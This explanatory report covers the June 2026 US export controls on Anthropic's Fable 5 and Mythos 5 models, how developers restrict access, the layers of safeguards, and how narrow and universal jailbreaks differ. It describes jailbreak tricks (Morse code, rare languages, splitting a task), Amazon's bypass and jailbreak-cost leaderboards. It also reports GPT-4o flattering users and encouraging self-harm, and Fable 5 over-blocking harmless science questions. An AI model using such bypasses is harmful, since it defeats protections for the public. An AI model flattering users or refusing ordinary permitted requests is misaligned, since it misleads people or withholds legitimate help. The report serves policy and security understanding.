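# Government requests to restrict access to frontier AI models, and how developers can limit access

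## What does restricting access to an AI model involve?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), develop these models and sell the public access to them. The skills that make a frontier model valuable to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone attack a computer network or design a dangerous virus. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using the model for harm. Safeguards sometimes fail, and a government that learns of a failure may judge the model dangerous and ask or order its developer to restrict access. This can mean cutting off some or all users, or limiting what the model will do for them.

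The central case dates from June 2026. The US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check nationality, switched both off for everyone. (In US export rules a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual such as a refugee, and any organisation not incorporated in the US.)

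### How a hosted model reaches its users

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never hold the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the working model together with its architecture.

Users can reach the same model in several ways. Anthropic has its own apps, such as the chatbot Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code. It also offers an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Cloud companies resell access too, sometimes in more than one way. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through its own service, Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on AWS infrastructure. It also offered the model through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates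 and AWS bills for. Customers also build their own products on the model. For example, programmers who use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, could pick Fable 5 from a menu in their code editor.

Access can end at any of these points, but different companies control them. Anthropic can close accounts on its own apps and API, but it had to ask AWS to end access on Bedrock. Reuters, in *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, carried AWS's notice that Anthropic wanted access revoked for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across every version of Copilot the same day. Customers can also limit access, since Copilot kept Fable 5 off for business users until their administrator enabled it.

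Cutting off everyone is fairly simple, because each company that serves the model only has to stop serving it. Cutting off only some users is harder, because the less directly people reach the model, the less the developer knows about them. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for how developers should respond to dangers that emerge after release, noted that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' products. To tell those people apart, the developer would need its customers to check identities and share the results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, raised the same problem for employers, since a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent without ever logging in to Anthropic.

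A developer can also restrict a model without removing it. *Deployment Corrections* lists many intermediate steps: blocking particular users, serving only approved users, capping the number of requests, disabling functions such as web browsing, or forbidding certain uses. It argues for preparing these steps in advance because a full shutdown can break customers' applications, which in some industries could itself cause deaths.

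### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, it loses nearly all of these controls.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Taking down the official copy would make such a model harder to find, but copies already on other people's machines would still work.

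Safeguards are also weaker when users run the model on their own computers, because they can leave out any external filter and no company sees their requests. The only safeguard left is any caution the developer trained into the model, and a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can often remove it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

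Developers therefore need to decide whether to restrict access to a model before they publish its weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba can still change who has access to that version.

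### The layers of safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides safeguards into those that developers build into the model during training and those that operate around it once it is in use. A hosted frontier model normally has both.

Refusal training belongs to the first group. Developers show the model examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. They also collect prompts that have bypassed its refusals and train it to resist those, but this works best against known attacks, and people keep inventing new ones.

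Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the main model, that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage alternative. A probe that needs very little computation monitors the main model's internal activity in every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system passes it to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. According to Anthropic, this adds about 1% to the computation required.

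Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, it explained that flagged requests go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply being refused, and that the user receives a notice of the switch. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this over-blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company said the classifiers still intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic can also change what the classifiers block after launch, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that blocks far fewer harmless biology questions.

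Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests that each seem innocent. Developers therefore also monitor use after the fact, which requires keeping records. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. This was a significant concession to ask of businesses, because every other Claude model in Copilot ran with no data retention at the time of the June launch. When Fable 5.1 arrived in Copilot in September 2026, GitHub still listed retention as the default but offered exemptions to certain large customers.

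The last layer, access rules, determines who may use the model. These rules range from bans on abusive accounts to trusted access, a tier open only to users or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some known methods are simple. Bengio and colleagues describe users writing a request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data. Another method is to split a task into parts that each look innocent. For example, a would-be car thief might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires connect to it. Many current models resist most of these tricks.

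A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as offensive hacking in general. A serious cyberattack has many stages, including finding a way in, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and taking data out. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one stage and meet the safeguards again at the next. A narrow jailbreak may also yield nothing harmful if it only unblocks requests in the safety margin, which were probably innocent.

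No developer claims to have prevented all jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. The company said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and costly that its monitoring would catch them before anyone used them at scale. Before launch, it paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

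### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic and Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) both reported at launch that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic charged the same price for both. Fable 5 went on general sale with all the classifiers described above. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards so that they could use the model's full abilities to find and fix flaws. It also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

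In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rates Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 made no progress on the company's hacking tests when its classifiers were set to block. The safeguards account for the entire gap between the two models, though nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them.

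A failed safeguard causes more alarm on Fable 5 than on an ordinary model because Anthropic considered the model behind Fable 5's classifiers too dangerous to sell openly without them. Someone who tricks a weak model into answering gets only what that model can produce. A universal jailbreak for hacking on Fable 5 would give any customer roughly what Mythos 5's approved users have, while a narrow jailbreak would expose only the behaviour it unblocks. A report that someone has "jailbroken Fable 5" could refer to either kind.

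### What a government can do

The mildest government measure is an informal request, which has no legal force. In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026). A company can in principle refuse, but it may feel pressure to comply if a competitor has just lost its best product to a government order.

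A negotiated limit goes further than a request, because the company and the government agree on which customers may have the model. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which companies got the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

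A licence requirement is binding and forbids a class of transactions unless the government permits them. The Commerce Department imposed the June requirement through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government can also relax such a requirement in steps, and this one gradually gave way to renewed negotiation. On 26 June, four days before the controls ended, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

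The most severe measure is an order to withdraw the model from everyone, including domestic users. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, from the digital-policy project CADE, notes that the June directive covered foreign nationals and did not demand a general shutdown. A general shutdown followed anyway, so a measure's legal severity is a poor guide to how many people lose access.

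### Three questions to keep apart

People debating these cases tend to conflate the questions of whether someone can bypass a safeguard, whether the bypass gives an attacker anything new, and whether restricting access is the right response.

Whether someone can bypass a safeguard is the easiest question to settle, and the answer is nearly always yes. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk, in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, reports that they got usable information for planning an attack from each one in under 12 hours. There were too few trials to rank the four, but if all of them fail, a bypass alone is not a reason to single out one model.

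Whether an attacker gains anything from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this in a later post on Fable 5's safeguards with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would add nothing today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic made a similar argument about the bypass that led to the June directive. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that much weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced on harder targets. It also comes from the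 company with the most to lose.

Even when a bypass does help attackers, a developer may be able to address it without cutting off users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company argued in June that a narrow jailbreak should never be grounds for recalling a widely used model, since the same standard would halt every new release in the industry. This argument is strong if the jailbreak was the government's only concern. However, Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, cites reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised access from China. Testing the jailbreak cannot show whether that worry was justified.

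## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

US officials and Anthropic disagreed about who should have access to the company's most capable models even before Fable 5 went on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws to release openly. It shared the model only with selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme started with 12 US launch partners and added about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it.

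The trouble began when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told them that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other news accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

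The Post, citing unnamed sources, also reported that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak prompted the June order but was not its only cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, the company whose warning set off the crackdown.

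### The release on 9 June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, but gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had the April model. Dianne Na Penn, one of the company's heads of product, told Nolan (2026) that it was releasing Fable 5 now because it felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards.

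Unnamed people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an unnamed source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and nobody had objected.

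The weaker claim is probably more accurate, because no formal approval existed. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The Irish Times noted that the order did not give the government power to block a model.

### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within about two days of the model's release. Amazon reported this to Anthropic first.

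Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the matter reached the government on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his team's findings on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

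Other accounts differ on the details. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other unnamed companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation to Friday. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan reports that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

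Jeffrey Kessler, the only official to testify about Amazon's role, played it down. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. At a congressional hearing in July, a House member asked him whether Jassy had raised concerns before the department acted. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, which he attributed to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

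Officials had about a day to evaluate Amazon's findings before they acted. But they had been experimenting with Mythos for several weeks, so Kessler may have meant an assessment of what the model could do rather than of the jailbreak. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the rules did not require a review.

### The disputed refusal

On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market, and the company had not done so by late afternoon. Anthropic and the officials disagree about how long the officials spent asking and how much they explained.

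The longest estimate is that senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* attributes this estimate to Politico, and Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* attributes it to officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

| Who gives the account | What they say happened | Named? |
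|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, in a post on X | The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls. | Yes |
| Administration officials, as reported by NDTV and Financial Express | Senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. | No |
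| An administration official, to Axios | Officials talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday and failed to get the model pulled. | No |
| A source at Anthropic, to Axios | The government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. | No |
| A source familiar with Anthropic, to Nolan | Nobody in the government had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. | No |

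The 24-hour and 90-minute figures can both be true. Amazon was raising the alarm around early Thursday evening, 24 hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. The 24 hours may therefore cover the whole episode, including time officials spent talking to each other, while the 90 minutes cover only the final ultimatum.

The accounts of the order of events are harder to reconcile. The official who spoke to Axios said that hours of persuasion took place early on Friday, before the 1 pm call. The Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and his colleagues spoke with the administration after learning that it would impose the export rules. The official's account implies that Anthropic had most of a day to consider a pause, while the source's implies that the company was arguing against a decision officials had already made.

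The refusal itself is less in doubt. Sacks is the only person on the government's side to have described it under his own name, and he is not neutral, since he had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to capture its regulators. But Anthropic's position is close to what he describes. According to Politico's account, which Nolan summarises, Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic made the same argument about the bypass in its public statement that evening, which did not mention a request to withdraw the model or a 90-minute deadline.

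In 90 minutes, Anthropic could only have withdrawn the model, so Sacks' phrase "fix or withdraw" makes the choice sound wider than it was. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem takes weeks of research, and Anthropic took about two weeks to build and test the classifier that now blocks Amazon's technique. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough, and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

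### The letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. The licence requirement applied even to the company's foreign employees.

Reuters later saw a copy of the letter. According to its report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (carried by the Miami Herald), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics about the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally, but the company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order. Export lawyers soon questioned whether the law Lutnick cited covers a model that people use remotely.

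The letter formally required less than officials had wanted that afternoon, because it left Americans free to use both models. But it led to a shutdown for everyone, as a US official confirmed to the Financial Times. The newsletter Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government had wanted to end Americans' access to Fable 5 too, and used export controls because it knew the company would have to shut the model down. The earlier demand to withdraw both models supports this reading, but it does not show that officials chose export controls for that reason.

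The shutdown took several hours. Willison (2026) reported in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he could still use the model at 9:01 pm Eastern, so he ran a script that sent it a short request about once a minute. The request at 9:58 pm got an answer, but the one at 9:59 pm returned an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 had been on general sale for a little over three days. Anthropic's other models kept working.

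### The suspected access from China

The next day, the news outlet Semafor published a second explanation. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and said it was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had got in or how the White House had found out.

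An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that the company blocks use of its products from within China. This denial covers the June conversations, but not the government's request some weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company. Gizmodo took the South Korean company to be the group in Semafor's report, which is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

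The story also changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan and Financial Express both wrote that the suspected group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Albergotti's article does not make that connection. It concerns Mythos, which only approved organisations could use, whereas Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. If the suspicion was about a Glasswing member, the weak point was Anthropic's choice of partners, and a better classifier would not have helped. Lutnick's letter does not settle the matter either, because Reuters described it as citing a risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models, not a known case.

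### The talks

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials almost daily, a person close to the company told Reuters. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday the company's staff met the Commerce Department. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

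Officials described different conditions for ending the dispute, which may have been part of the difficulty. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough. Another had told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan describe a third demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could meet the first condition with a new classifier. It had no control over the second, and many security experts doubt that any developer could meet the third.

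The talks also took place amid suspicion about the government's motive. Earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The label barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work. Sacks said the June order had nothing to do with that dispute. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted on X that every passing day showed why his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. Neither statement shows why Lutnick acted, but Hegseth's made it easier for critics to see the order as retaliation.

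The mood improved later that week. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore both models and include a joint method for judging the danger of future jailbreaks. The same day, an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return within days. There was also pressure from outside the talks. A letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), raised questions about the new use of export powers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

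Anthropic also changed who represented it in the negotiations. People familiar with them told Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, that Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed hands-off to reduce friction. Lutnick addressed his next two letters to Brown.

### The partial exemption of 26 June

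On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for some users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex to the new letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

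*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, which means many of them, including the partners abroad, were still waiting for access.

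Mythos 5 came back first, even though it lacked the cybersecurity safeguards whose weakness on Fable 5 had caused the alarm, because its exemption relied on knowing who the users were. The government could review a list of 100 organisations and remove any it distrusted. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, so preventing misuse depended entirely on its safeguards. The exemption also covered the named organisations' foreign staff, so nobody had to sort employees by nationality.

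Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz could determine what Anthropic had done to satisfy him.

### The end of the controls and what Anthropic promised

On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The wording implies that something had changed since 12 June, and Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique in that time. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the new classifier alone does not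 explain why the government withdrew the controls.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's apps and API on Wednesday 1 July. Cloud companies were to restore access as soon as they could. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government's legal order had ended and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model to anyone, but the company said it was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could get access.

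Two documents describe what Anthropic promised in return, and they differ slightly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lists three commitments: to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic gave a longer list the same day and presented it as an expansion of work it was already doing:

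- **Early access for testers.** Before the broad release of any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will be able to test both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work alongside them.
- **Rapid sharing of jailbreaks.** When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also let the government see its reports on malicious users before it publishes them.
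- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic put no figures or deadlines on any of these. It did not say how early the testers would get a model, how fast it would report a jailbreak or how much computing power it would provide. It also did not say what would happen if government testers objected to a release, the question that caused the crisis in June.

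The government's side of the agreement is just as vague. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises the company no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has to judge what would satisfy the Commerce Department. So far it seems to have judged correctly. In an interview that Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported at the start of September, Lutnick said his department now trusted the company because "they've done what we asked."

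## How serious is a given bypass, and who decides?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article based on Politico's reporting, reports that the negotiators agreed the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents. They began drafting criteria covering how far a jailbreak compromised the safeguards, which model abilities it exposed, and what harm could follow in practice.

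Anthropic called Amazon's jailbreak minor because weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and because the technique had unblocked only behaviour that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution.

### The same tasks on weaker models

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the code that exploited one of them.

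Anthropic named three models that could find the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested on the exploit succeeded: those three, OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, and four more Claude models, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not say whether Haiku could also have found the flaw it exploited.

On these results, Amazon's technique gave its users only what they could have got from a cheaper model. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 matters most, because it is a Chinese model and a US export order to Anthropic does not stop a foreign intelligence service from using it.

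The re-test does not show what the technique could do with harder targets. That would require running it on flaws that no weaker model can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no hacking abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its post described no such test. The post also omitted how many attempts each model needed and whether the testers told the models where to look.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. This was her expectation, not a test result, but she is outside the company.

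### How a jailbreak can succeed without reaching anything dangerous

Anthropic's other argument depends on the safety margin. If all cybersecurity requests were ordered from plainly innocent to plainly criminal, a classifier would block everything past a certain point, which Anthropic sets well inside the innocent part. The safety margin is the range between that point and where dangerous requests begin.

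A weak jailbreak makes a request look slightly safer than it is. This lets through requests near the blocking threshold, but not more dangerous ones. Anthropic said at the end of June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was weak.

A few days later Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. They should always block requests such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block writing exploits and breaking into networks, even though security professionals do both for work. Lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is acceptable in principle, but the classifiers still block a large share of it as part of the safety margin. They should allow debugging and installing patches, and blocking either is probably a mistake.

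Finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic counts it as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. But someone who asks a model to check a program for flaws does not know beforehand how hard they will be to find, and the classifier cannot reliably predict this either. Anthropic may therefore be right that Amazon's results stayed within the safety margin, but the same technique could have exceeded it if used on a program whose flaws were harder to find.

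The exploit is also hard to describe as a safety-margin case. Anthropic called everything in Amazon's report routine defensive work, but it lists exploit development in its own high-risk group. The better defence of this example is that eight weaker models could write the same code.

Anthropic has since changed what it blocks. In September 2026 it said that Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon may now be able to get some of what it needed a jailbreak for in June with an ordinary request. Anthropic still keeps a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5.

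### The repair and its cost

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to block the bypass with its new classifier. In the small share of cases where Amazon's technique still works, Anthropic says the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The success rate of over 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the next one. The figure is also Anthropic's own, though Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a cybersecurity newsletter article, states that CAISI independently verified it. In its post, Anthropic reports only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards and gives no figures from CAISI's tests.

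The repair's new classifier wrongly blocks more requests. Anthropic did not say how many more, but other sources indicate how much Fable 5 was already blocking. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 answered 93% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, ranking second among the models compared. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, its score fell to 56% and its rank to 94th. Because these were science questions, the results mostly show the effect of the biology and chemistry classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and used the question "What is protein?" as an illustration.

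Developers can reduce the number of legitimate requests they block over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier, and in its own tests this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. By September it also reported fewer mistaken blocks of cybersecurity requests on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch.

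### Can a developer close every hole?

Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that White House officials made it a condition of Fable's release that nobody could bypass its safeguards. This demand went well beyond blocking one jailbreak technique. The concern behind it, as Resilient Cyber summarises it, is that if a jailbreak can make a frontier model produce offensive hacking tools, those tools could reach people who threaten national security. On this view, any hole in such a model's safeguards matters, even if the first person to find it gets only harmless results.

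When someone reports a new jailbreak, nobody knows yet how much else it unblocks, and finding out takes time. Attackers may also be able to combine several narrow jailbreaks. If the model is better at hacking than nearly all human experts, an official could reasonably treat a new jailbreak as serious until someone has tested how much it unblocks.

But this only justifies caution while the measuring is going on, not a requirement that a model have zero jailbreaks before release, which no developer could meet. Toner told the Financial Times it was widely agreed that "you cannot fully fix jail breaks in these models". Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had just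 restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak. The proof means that some bypass always exists, but it does not show how long one takes to find or whether it unlocks anything harmful.

Developers can make jailbreaks more expensive to find, and they differ enormously in how well they do this. In July 2026 the AI security non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model and covered cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

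| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

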